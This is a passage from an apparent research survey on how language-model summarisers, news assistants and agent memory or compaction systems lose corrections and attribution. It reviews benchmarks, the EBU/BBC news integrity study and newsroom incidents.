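With these two rates, anywhere between 10% and 50% of summaries could be misleading. A test therefore has to count the summaries that include the claim without its correction, rather than only measure how often the summariser keeps corrections.

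Repetition also favours the old claim. A report may give its main figure in the opening, in the body and in the conclusion, while the correction appears once. If each of three mentions has a separate 60% chance of reaching the summary, at least one gets through 94% of the time, and the share of summaries with only the old figure rises from 30% to 47%. (Real summarisers do not pick sentences one at a time like this, so the calculation only shows the direction of the effect.)

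Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on actual summaries in *Detect, Remask, Repair*. They built StreamSum, a set of synthetic timelines based on real news stories, in which later updates revise a number, shift responsibility to someone else or reverse an outcome. A small model, Llama-3-8B, summarised the first half of each timeline and, separately, the whole timeline. The researchers scored both summaries against the whole timeline with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text supports a summary, where 1 is best. The half-timeline summaries averaged 0.54 and the full-timeline summaries 0.86.

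The early summaries scored badly because the model had not yet seen the updates. The 0.86 is more relevant here because the model had both the original claims and the updates. It suggests that the model usually reported the current version, but an average score doesn't measure how many summaries kept a claim that an update had overturned. The researchers also used AlignScore to select the timelines where later updates mattered most, which created part of the gap between the two scores.

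Zou and colleagues also compared writing a new summary with editing the old one. A version of the same model that finds and criticises errors in the early summary, then revises it, scored only 0.72. On summaries of everyday conversations, where later remarks seldom overturn earlier ones, editing did slightly better than rewriting (0.86 against 0.83). When a correction changes a lot, it seems safer to rewrite the summary from the full text than to patch the old one.

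### Frontier models and long records

Stronger models have been given a simpler test, in which a value in a record changes many times and the model has to give the latest one. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists that assigned values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". When each category had three values, the models gave the latest one 94% of the time on average. When each had 300, for a total of 13,800 entries, the average fell to 3%.

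In 56% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. In most of the others it gave no value, and it almost never made one up. *Unable to Forget* (2025), which reports an earlier test of this kind, found that wrong answers tend to be recent values when there have been few updates, but may be much older ones when there have been many.

Models varied widely around the averages. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the latest value almost as well as the first, while OpenAI's o1 ranked top for first values but 35th for latest values.

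In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. When a prompt changed a single value 256 times, GPT-5 and Gemini gave the latest value in all 36 trials, while the older GPT-4o gave an outdated one in 32. The researchers then wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations each, in which items moved between 16 slots. When asked what was in a given slot at the end, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18, and another nine of its answers were cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final state of the slots instead of the history.

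These logs are much harder than a corrected report because a model has to work through a long chain of moves, each dependent on the ones before it. A report with one corrected figure is closer to the test that GPT-5 and Gemini passed. One variant is more like a correction because an operation counts only if a later line confirms it. Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 of these right, compared with 16 of 17 when each line stated its effect directly. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that a model may struggle when a distant line changes the status of an earlier one.

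Guo and colleagues also tested whether smaller open models had lost the current value when they gave an old one. They trained a simple classifier to read the value from the model's internal state. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%, so the model had the information but failed to use it.

The researchers explain outdated answers in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text as it produces each word. In their simplified model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. In an invented example, the current value gets 40% of the attention and three old values get 20% each. The answer would then be outdated 60% of the time, even though the current value gets more attention than any single old one.

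### The pull of a corrected statement

A model that has read a correction can answer correctly and still be closer to the wrong answer than if it had never read the old claim. Ding (2026) measured this effect in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*. Most of the study uses sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", but one experiment uses plain corrections.

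Ding wrote 200 short texts from ten templates. In one, the model reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text then continues "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding records the probabilities that the model gives to "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word. The measure is the difference between their logarithms:

M = log P(Thursday) − log P(Monday)

The word "Thursday" might become more likely just because it appeared in the text. Ding therefore used a control in which the first sentence is "The dinner is on Thursday", so the model still reads the word, but never as the day of the meeting. The pull of the corrected value is M in the correction text minus M in the control.

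In eight of nine open models, the pull was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats (natural-log units), meaning that the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction cut the odds of the old value to about a ninth.

A wrong value can become more probable without becoming the model's answer. Suppose that "Thursday" and "Monday" are the only options and that a model gives Thursday a 1% chance in the control. Multiplying the odds by ten raises this to about 9%, and a model that picks the most likely word still answers "Monday". If Thursday starts at 20%, the same multiplication raises it to about 71%, and the model gets the day wrong. Ding reports the size of the shift in probability but not the number of wrong answers. This measurement does not establish the claim in the paper's discussion that the eight models still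 prefer the corrected value.

Ding then investigated how the old value reaches the answer. A language model builds an internal representation at each position in the text, using attention to draw on earlier positions. Ding cut some of these connections:

- Blocking the answer's access to the correction increased the pull in all nine models, which confirmed that the method worked.
- In six models, blocking the answer's access to the old statement left the pull intact. But when Ding blocked every later position from the old statement, the pull largely disappeared. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 110% of the pull remained in the first case and 12% in the second.
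- In the other three models, blocking only the answer's access at least halved the pull, so these models seem to read the old statement directly.

In the six models, "Thursday" reaches the answer through the positions that follow the old statement, including the correction itself. This makes some sense, since a model may well need to connect a correction with what it corrects. The two largest models in the test, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were among the three that read the old statement directly, so the indirect route may be less typical of large models.

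The pull stayed largely intact when Ding replaced the model's internal representation of the old statement with one from a text where the word "Mistake:" preceded the statement. Ding had expected the pull to shrink.

Ding concludes that removing the old text works better than adding a correction. But a summariser that is never given the old figure cannot warn readers who still use it. A developer could give the model only the corrected text and have ordinary software add a line about the old figure afterwards, though Ding did not test this. The experiment used fixed templates and one-word answers, so the old text's effect on a full summary could be larger or smaller.

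*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested the finished answers of ten models on function calls, code, database queries and maths problems. In some conversations, the user proposed a change and then rejected it, so the original request stood. In others, the user replaced the original request. Where a model answered correctly without the change of mind but wrongly with it, the wrong answer contained the rejected proposal in 446 of 748 cases (60%) and the replaced request in 201 of 649 (31%). These counts include explanations and code comments, so some answers may have mentioned the rejected or replaced content only to say that it no longer applied.

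*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how traces of a wrong assumption can remain in a model's writing after the user corrects it. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

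In tests by Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50.0% of tasks when the clear version of the request came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous version did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. They acknowledge that the order of the information may explain part of this difference. Both models are also old by now. Leftovers from early assumptions were most common in code, where one such assumption can shape the whole program.

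A model's earlier answers seem to cause much of the problem. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70% to 90% of errors in long conversations to mistakes in the model's previous replies. A model that has already written a summary with the 40 million figure is in a similar position when it receives the April note. Starting a new conversation with both documents would at least remove the old summary from the model's context.

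### The same problem in people

Psychologists call the corresponding human tendency the continued influence effect. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* recounts an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a news report about a warehouse fire. The report blamed carelessly stored flammable materials and later retracted this claim. The readers acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the retracted cause when they answered questions about the fire.

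These experiments often include a group that never reads the false claim, which serves the same purpose as Ding's control. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the claim, but often not to that group's level.

The causes may be quite different, though. People may remember the claim but fail to recall its correction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* supports another explanation, that readers build a mental picture of the event and do not fully update it. This second explanation depends on the claim having a place in a story, as a cause of the fire does. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that this might also be why the evidence is mixed for false claims about a person's character, since those experiments often present a list of unrelated acts. The models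 showed a pull even with Ding's sentence about a meeting, which has no story for a reader to update.

People and models also seem to respond differently to a reminder. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports an experiment in which a retracted claim influenced readers less when the text explicitly reminded them of it. Guo and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen2.5-7B. When they moved a sentence that marked the old value as no longer current closer to the question, the share of answers giving the old value rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o never gave the old value with the sentence in either position. Wording such as "not the 40 million first reported" may therefore carry some risk when a small model reads the summary, and probably much less with a stronger one.

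### Withdrawing too much

Suppose the March report had recommended a backup system for two reasons: the 40 million euro loss and a demand from the company's insurer. The April note weakens only the first reason. A summary that accounts for the correction would still be wrong if it reported that the author no longer recommends the system.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested for this kind of mistake in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers "B". The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, who has the highest score. In a matching case, A has 9 points and B has 7, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer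 to A.

Ten open models almost always got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. The 46.7% figure rose to 74.5% when the researchers asked for a short explanation before the answer. The researchers also adapted three existing problem sets, one about where people are (bAbI) and two about logical deduction (FOLIO and ProofWriter).

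| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Answer should stay the same: direct answer | Answer should stay the same: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct answer | Answer should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

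The 46.7% is an average of very different results. When the answer should stay the same, OLMo-3-7B was right 0.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. When the answer should change, OLMo was right 98.9% of the time. A model that ignored B and chose the better of the other two would get almost exactly OLMo's scores. Some models' explanations show them doing this. In one case, Gemma 3 27B stopped considering a candidate who had only lost priority. It picked another candidate for having "the highest score at 774", although the one it ignored had 837.

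Another mistake was to treat a statement as false when it had only lost its support. In a ProofWriter problem, Qwen3-32B correctly noted that it could no longer derive the statement. The correct answer was therefore "Unknown", but the model answered "False". If the company withdrew the 40 million figure without replacing it, a summariser could make the same mistake by writing "The outage did not cost 40 million euros", which would claim more than the company had said.

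Logicians distinguished giving up a belief from accepting its opposite long before language models existed, in a 1985 theory of belief change known as AGM. Truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979, store the reasons for each conclusion, so that when one reason is withdrawn, a program can check whether any others still support the conclusion.

A comparison by Park and colleagues shows that most earlier tests of language models left out the case in which a conclusion survives the removal of a premise. Belief-R (2024) adds new premises but doesn't withdraw any. ReviseQA (2025) removes premises only when this changes the answer, and in DeltaLogic (2026) the right answer after a removal is always "Unknown". On removals like these, a model can score well by abandoning its answer every time. Yang and Jia (2026) instead studied whether models admit that their own earlier answers were wrong,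 and found that they rarely do.

Instructions helped only a little. When the answer should stay the same, telling models to judge from the remaining evidence, for example by keeping the previous answer if that evidence still supports it, raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across five models and all four tasks. General advice to read carefully added 1.4 points.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) worked much better, raising accuracy on these cases by an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. On the priority task, it took Qwen3-14B from 17.1% to 99.8%. But models trained on the priority task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the other three, so they may have learned the pattern of that task more than a general habit of checking what evidence is left. To get a summariser to handle withdrawals well, a developer would probably have to train it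 on summaries, including some where the correction doesn't change the main conclusion.

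## How a quoted claim becomes the author's own

Only a few words, such as "a consultancy forecasts" or "according to the minister", mark a claim as quoted, with no separate notice for a summariser to look for. If a summary drops those words or attaches them to somebody else, it changes who appears to be making the claim, even though the claim itself stays the same.

### Five ways to lose the holder

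The table applies each kind of loss to the outage report. The sentence about insurance premiums is newly invented, because a nested quotation needs a second speaker.

| What goes missing | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting verb | A consultancy forecasts that outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year. | Outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year. |
| The name, behind a passive verb | A consultancy forecasts that outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year. | Outages are expected to cost the company 90 million euros next year. |
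| One speaker in a nested quotation | The consultancy reports that insurers expect premiums to double. | The consultancy expects premiums to double. |
| The author's rejection | The consultancy forecasts 90 million euros, but it assumes far more outages than we have ever had. | The report points to costs of 90 million euros next year. |
| The difference between citing a figure and standing behind it | A consultancy forecasts that outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year. | The company's report forecasts costs of 90 million euros. |

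All five happen in practice. Most of the real examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

When the Czech broadcaster asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot left out the attribution, so his opinion read as a description of the alliance.

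The passive is a milder loss, because "is expected to" at least shows that somebody holds the view. Hagar and colleagues found the same habit in their TikTok study, where the tools hedged with phrases like "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. A second summariser can easily lose the hedge by shortening "are expected to cost" to "will cost", which removes the last sign that the claim was somebody's forecast.

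When quotations are nested, the reader may never reach the original speaker. Asked about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini attributed a claim about the gesture's intended audience to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. An agent's memory can lose the attribution altogether, for example by storing a colleague's remark about the user as a fact about the user.

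An author often describes a position in one sentence and rejects it in the next, so a summariser can drop the rejection even if it copies the rest exactly. In the EBU study, Copilot answered a question about China's exports using an article about a radio debate, but gave only one of the two opposing views. In another answer, it presented as fact the White House's account of how Donald Trump had calculated tariffs, although several economists had refuted that account.

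Finally, a summariser can credit a document with a claim it only cites. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and forest fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of a German broadcaster, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini went further and listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what other people said about him.

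Naming the wrong source for a claim is probably worse than naming none. Someone who reads that outages "are expected to cost 90 million euros" may ask who expects it. If the summary wrongly says "The company's report forecasts 90 million euros", the reader already has an answer, and it sounds authoritative.

### How often the name disappears

If the author accepts a claim and nobody disputes it, a short summary can state it directly, without naming who made it. But models also leave out names when they have them, and some do this much more often than others.

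In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked them to briefly summarise the context in which each was written. In one version of the test, the prompt also included five quotations with their authors' names, always including the one in question, so the models didn't need to remember who had written it.

In a set of 7,656 quotations divided equally between White, Black, Latino and Asian authors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to name the right author 1% to 3% of the time, depending on the group. GPT-5.1 failed 4% to 12% of the time, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B failed 16% to 32% of the time. Across the models, the failure rate was on average 6 percentage points lower for White authors than for Latino and Asian authors, even though the researchers had matched the groups for fame by the number of Google results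 for each name.

Berman and colleagues do not claim that a model should always name the author. Their instructions made the name easy to omit, because the models had to answer in one sentence and nobody asked them who wrote the quotation. A summary of a whole report leaves more room for names, so these rates may not apply there. The test does show that giving a model the author's name is not enough to ensure that the name appears in the answer.

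In the TikTok study, Hagar and colleagues wrote five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. Gemini and NotebookLM each produced 15 answers, and ChatGPT produced ten because it could not take 300 documents.

| Tool | Answers with at least one hallucination | Average number in each of those answers |
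|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

(The paper's text has the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini the other way round, but only this order fits the number of answers from each tool.)

The table implies about 36 separate errors. The researchers found hallucinations in 30% of answers, but they give no separate figure for attribution drift, their term for an opinion that becomes a general statement. The classification scheme they borrowed had no category for it, and nearly all the errors ended up under "miscellaneous". The researchers suggest adding a category for lost attribution.

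Some of these cases must have been hard to judge. If a user asks for a list of arguments in favour of a ban, a reader could take a flat statement such as "TikTok endangers national security" as one of them. The statement becomes misleading once somebody copies it without the rest of the list.

Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did better because it attaches citations to its answers. That is plausible, but the tools differ in many other ways, and all three made the same kinds of error. A citation lets a reader click through and discover that a senator made the claim, but an agent that receives the text without the links sees only the unattributed claim.

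### What the broadcasters' study measured

The EBU study is far larger. The 22 broadcasters work across 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, and some added their own. Most prompts began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated more than 3,000 answers. The figures below come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, and an answer with several problems appears in more than one row.

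| Criterion | Answers with a significant problem | Lowest and highest rate at any broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the criteria | 45% | 26% to 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Direct quotations (1,053 answers that had one) | 12% | 2% to 25% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Editorialising (2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content) | 6% | 2% to 15% |

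The headline figure of 45% is a poor measure of lost attribution. Its largest component is sourcing problems, which include answers with no links and links to pages that did not contain the claim. These are faults, but an answer without links can still attribute every opinion to the right person. Gemini also raises the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants combined.

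One of Gemini's sourcing faults concerns who holds a claim. The journalists found wrong or uncheckable statements about where information came from in 54% of its answers, compared with 4% or less for each of the other assistants. For example, Gemini told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires. None of Gemini's five sources was from CBC, and CBC's journalists could find such statements only in interviews with experts. The prompt may have encouraged this, since Gemini seems to have responded to "use CBC News sources" by adding CBC's name without using its sources.

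The row on opinion and fact is the closest match to this section's subject. The journalists judged whether an answer made clear what was opinion and credited opinions to the right people. The 6% is roughly 160 answers. It leaves out some misattributed claims, because a quoted claim isn't always an opinion. For example, a journalist could reasonably treat the consultancy's figure of 90 million as a factual claim and mark a missing attribution under accuracy, sourcing or context instead.

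The 12% for quotations covers invented words, altered words, and real words attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT made the last of these errors when it credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The source had correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. Editorialising means adding a judgement that the source does not contain. For example, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the view that Trump's methods of setting tariffs were "simplistic, even flawed", words that RTBF had not used itself.

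The differences between broadcasters are hard to interpret. Each one rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions, so 1% is a single answer and 17% is about 20. Some journalists may also have been stricter than others. The differences between questions are easier to explain. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The Orbán question is difficult to answer without reporting what other people think.

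The assistants seem to have been improving. The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, and its share of answers with significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12% (about 43 of 362) in that round to 3% (about seven of 237) in the second, though the methods differed slightly. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so better subscriptions cannot explain the fall.

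At the time, the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. All the assistants have changed since. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into finer types. A change of holder can fall under several of them, including "inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution", "failure to adequately signpost opinion", "misleading or incorrect attribution of opinion" and "incorrect attribution of secondary/syndicated content". These types belong to three different chapters, on quotations, opinion and sourcing. Anybody who wanted a single rate for lost or changed holders would have to go back to the answers and count them again. (DIAL-SUMMER, a scheme for errors in summaries of conversations,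 has a related category called viewpoint distortion.)

### Forecasts that lose their odds

A forecast belongs to a particular forecaster, and it usually includes a probability, a range and a date. The EBU's examples show how a summary can name the right forecaster and still misreport the forecast. Neither Hagar and colleagues nor the EBU gives a separate error rate for forecasts and estimates.

After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey published an early estimate from a computer model. According to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini's answer to RTVE was that the agency "had initially estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000". This answer attributes the estimate to the agency and describes it as an early one, but it leaves out the 35%, so a reader cannot tell that the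 model gave a 65% probability to a toll outside that range.

Perplexity reported the range to the Italian broadcaster Rai and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". The caveat describes the wrong kind of uncertainty. An unconfirmed figure is normally a count that somebody still has to check, but the range was a model's output from the immediate aftermath.

The outage report could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the consultancy had written that there was a one-in-five chance of costs reaching 90 million euros. The sentence "The consultancy forecasts costs of 90 million euros" would then have the right number and the right source, but the consultancy would never have made that forecast.

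A single wrong verb can do similar damage. On 28 July 2025, the financial news service Bloomberg reported in a newsflash that Chile's finance minister expected an exception from American copper tariffs. About ten minutes later, it issued a correction saying that the minister hoped for one. Gotham (2025), in *We Can’t Always Tell if AI Got the Right Answer*, traces the mistake to Bloomberg's AI and reports that the copper price in New York fell by more than 3.25% within a minute. Chile produces more copper than any other country, so traders had good reason to care about the difference.

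A translation error seems the most likely explanation, though Gotham rules it out. The minister's interview used the Spanish verb "esperar", which can mean "hope" or "expect".

Two days later, Trump left refined copper out of the new tariff. Anyone who had bet on a lower price because of the false newsflash would have made money. The newsflash was still false, because it was a claim about what the minister expected, and later events could not change what he had said.

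### Summaries in the newsroom

Bloomberg began publishing AI summaries above its articles in January 2025. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Price (2025) in *NY Times*. Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its standards. Both figures can be right if Bloomberg had published at least 3,600 summaries, though the number of corrections excludes errors that nobody noticed.

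Only some of the AI summaries that Bloomberg removed had errors about who made a claim. The Washington Times (2025) describes one that lacked attribution for when tariffs were due to start. The date may have been right, but the summary presented somebody's statement about a future event as settled. Another wrongly reported that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans, attributing to the union a position it had not taken. A third was removed for an unspecified "inaccuracy".

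A year later, The New York Times made the opposite error and attributed a model's words to a person. In an article about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, published on 14 April 2026, the paper quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats" who should resign their seats that night. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the quotation was an AI tool's summary of Poilievre's views, which the tool had put in quotation marks.

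The tool changed the substance of Poilievre's remarks as well as the wording. In the speech quoted in the corrected article, he said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, which would leave the decision to voters. The false quotation was a demand for immediate resignation. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), he did not use the word "turncoats" in that speech.

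Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* says that a reader spotted the problem almost at once. The reader searched Poilievre's March speeches for the quotation, did not find it, and asked the reporter on social media on 15 April where it came from. The correction appeared more than two weeks later, on 1 May. Until then, any model that summarised the article faithfully would have attributed the words to Poilievre.

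Other journalists have made similar mistakes by working from a summary without checking the original. Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used three chatbots to summarise reports for a blog about journalism. The Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations it could not verify in 15 of 53 posts, and Vandermeersch admitted that he should have presented some of them as paraphrases. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica pasted a blog post into ChatGPT, ended up with a paraphrase of it in the notes, and published the paraphrase as the blogger's own words. Tobitt reports that the site has since banned using AI tools to extract or summarise anything it attributes to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

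People who know a story can still miss errors in an AI rewrite of it. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes an AI tool that the newspaper chain McClatchy uses to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. In the rewritten version of a Sacramento Bee article about sexual assault allegations against a politician, one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the error. The newspaper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction, so anyone who had saved or summarised the version with the error had no notice to find.

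## What is lost when an agent compresses its history into memory

An agent can lose track of a correction without anyone asking it for a summary. Suppose it is preparing the company's budget and has read both the March report and the April note. It then reads dozens of other files until its context window is nearly full. At that point, its software replaces the contents of the window with a short summary. If the summary includes the 40 million euro figure but omits the withdrawal, the agent will keep using the withdrawn number.

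### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe compaction in coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The details vary, but the steps are much the same:

1. The agent keeps a working history of messages, model responses and results from tools, and sends it to the model at every step.
2. When the history reaches a certain size, usually somewhat below the limit of the context window, the agent starts compaction.
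3. A language model receives the whole history with a standing request to summarise it. (Claude Code first tries cheaper measures, such as shortening long tool results.)
4. The summary replaces the history. At the next step, the model receives only the summary and anything that has happened since.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that summarisers focus on what the agent needs to continue its task, such as its objectives, the state of the work and the next steps. A retraction the agent read three hours ago may not look like any of these.

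The full transcript usually still exists on disk, but the agent stops working from it because that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to write one for every query. Instead, each new compaction starts from the previous summary. A withdrawal missing from the first summary will therefore be missing from the second, unless the agent happens to reopen the April note.

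The model also has to write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need from it. Tirmazi and colleagues compare this to a problem in communication theory. Alice has the whole history and sends Bob a single message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The researchers prove that the shortest summary that can answer a set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer them at that rate. Known limits on such messages therefore apply to compaction.

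These limits leave plenty of room for claim status. Suppose Bob has a list of 1,000 claims, and Alice must tell him which ones their authors have withdrawn. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations, so a message that is always right needs 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A summary in ordinary language needs more room, but the word "withdrawn" takes less space than the claim beside it. Lack of space can explain why a summary omits a claim, but it is a poor explanation for keeping the claim and dropping its status.

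Actual summaries can fall far short of the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and stated in advance that they would only ask whether a particular item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space.

### How memory consolidation differs

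Compaction lets an agent continue one task, while in consolidation a model writes short statements for later tasks. When a new task begins, software searches the stored statements and gives the agent a few that seem relevant. The agent does not normally see the conversation they came from.

The instructions for writing these statements can discourage the model from recording status. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a network, prompts its model to write each fact so that it makes sense by itself, because the original conversation will not be available later. The prompt also instructs the model not to add comments about confidence. A model could follow these instructions by storing "Outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year" without recording the claim's status.

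### When somebody else's claim becomes the user's

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consolidation preserves the difference between what a user said and what somebody else said. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, has 350 pairs of customer-service conversations, and the two in each pair differ only in who made a particular claim.

In one pair of conversations, the user asks about the cancellation policy for a flight. In the first, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven (an invented place). In the second, the user doesn't mention a home city, but the policy search returns a third-party report that the user lives in Asterhaven. A good memory of the second conversation would be "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven." If the model stores "The user's home city is Asterhaven", its memory no longer shows whether the claim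 came from the user or the report.

Zhan and colleagues call this an upgrade in authority, because the stored claim now appears to have the user's backing. Other pairs test whether a model turns an assistant's suggestion into a decision by the user, or a procedure from an outside document into a standing instruction. The researchers built the pairs by combining 50 conversations with seven such changes.

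The study tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, for 49 combinations. Five sets came from existing memory products, adapted so that every model received the same conversations and returned at most 16 memories. The results therefore describe the products' instructions more than the complete products.

Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not made, stored 8.2% with the source intact, and left out the remaining 74.0%. About 68% of those that reached memory therefore lost their source.

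GPT-5.5 with Mem0's older instructions was the only combination without an upgrade, and it stored none of the 350 claims. GPT-5.5 also had the lowest average upgrade rate of any model, 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of the claims and upgraded nearly half of those. Leaving a claim out may be right, since a passing report about where somebody lives is often not worth storing. The models did store claims more often when the user had made them (61.5%). But a system can have a low upgrade rate and still rarely keep a claim together with its source.

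The instructions made a large difference. In this table, each row covers all seven models and 2,450 claims that the user had not made. The last column shows the share of stored claims that the models upgraded.

| Instructions | What they require about sources | Claims stored | Stored claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (older) | Nothing specific | 8% | 95% |
| Researchers' version of Mem0 | Leave out information about origin | 17% | 96% |
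| Minimal | Nothing specific | 25% | 85% |
| Letta | Nothing specific | 30% | 73% |
| Graphiti | No comments about confidence | 33% | 72% |
| Mem0 (newer) | Attribute information correctly | 34% | 50% |
| LangMem | Add caveats to uncertain or reported information | 34% | 47% |

The models did best with the two sets containing a request for attribution or caveats, although those sets also differ from the others in other ways. Even with these, the models upgraded about half of what they stored.

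The type of claim mattered too. The models upgraded 72% of the claims they stored when a third party had reported a fact about the user, but only 21% when an outside source had suggested a preference. Perhaps it is easier to turn a reported address into the user's address than to turn "a website recommends window seats" into "the user prefers window seats".

To separate omission from upgrading, Zhan and colleagues marked one claim in each conversation and told the model to store it. With the minimal instructions, this raised the share of other people's claims in memory from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the share upgraded from 21.6% to 55.8%. When the researchers added an instruction to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, the models still stored 82.5% of the claims but upgraded only 9.9%.

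Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models, because the instruction did not eliminate upgrades. That fits GPT-5.4 mini, which still upgraded 29.7%, but it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well. Gemini had the highest average upgrade rate with the seven ordinary sets of instructions, but with marked claims the added instruction cut its rate from 56.3% to 0.6%, so it could evidently keep the source when told to. The researchers did not test the full instruction without marking a claim, so its effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

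A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each memory had kept its source. Another model checked 8,686 of its 44,100 judgements, including many difficult ones, and a third reviewed the disagreements. Using the majority judgement would have changed only 253 outcomes and raised the average upgrade rate from 17.8% to 18.0%.

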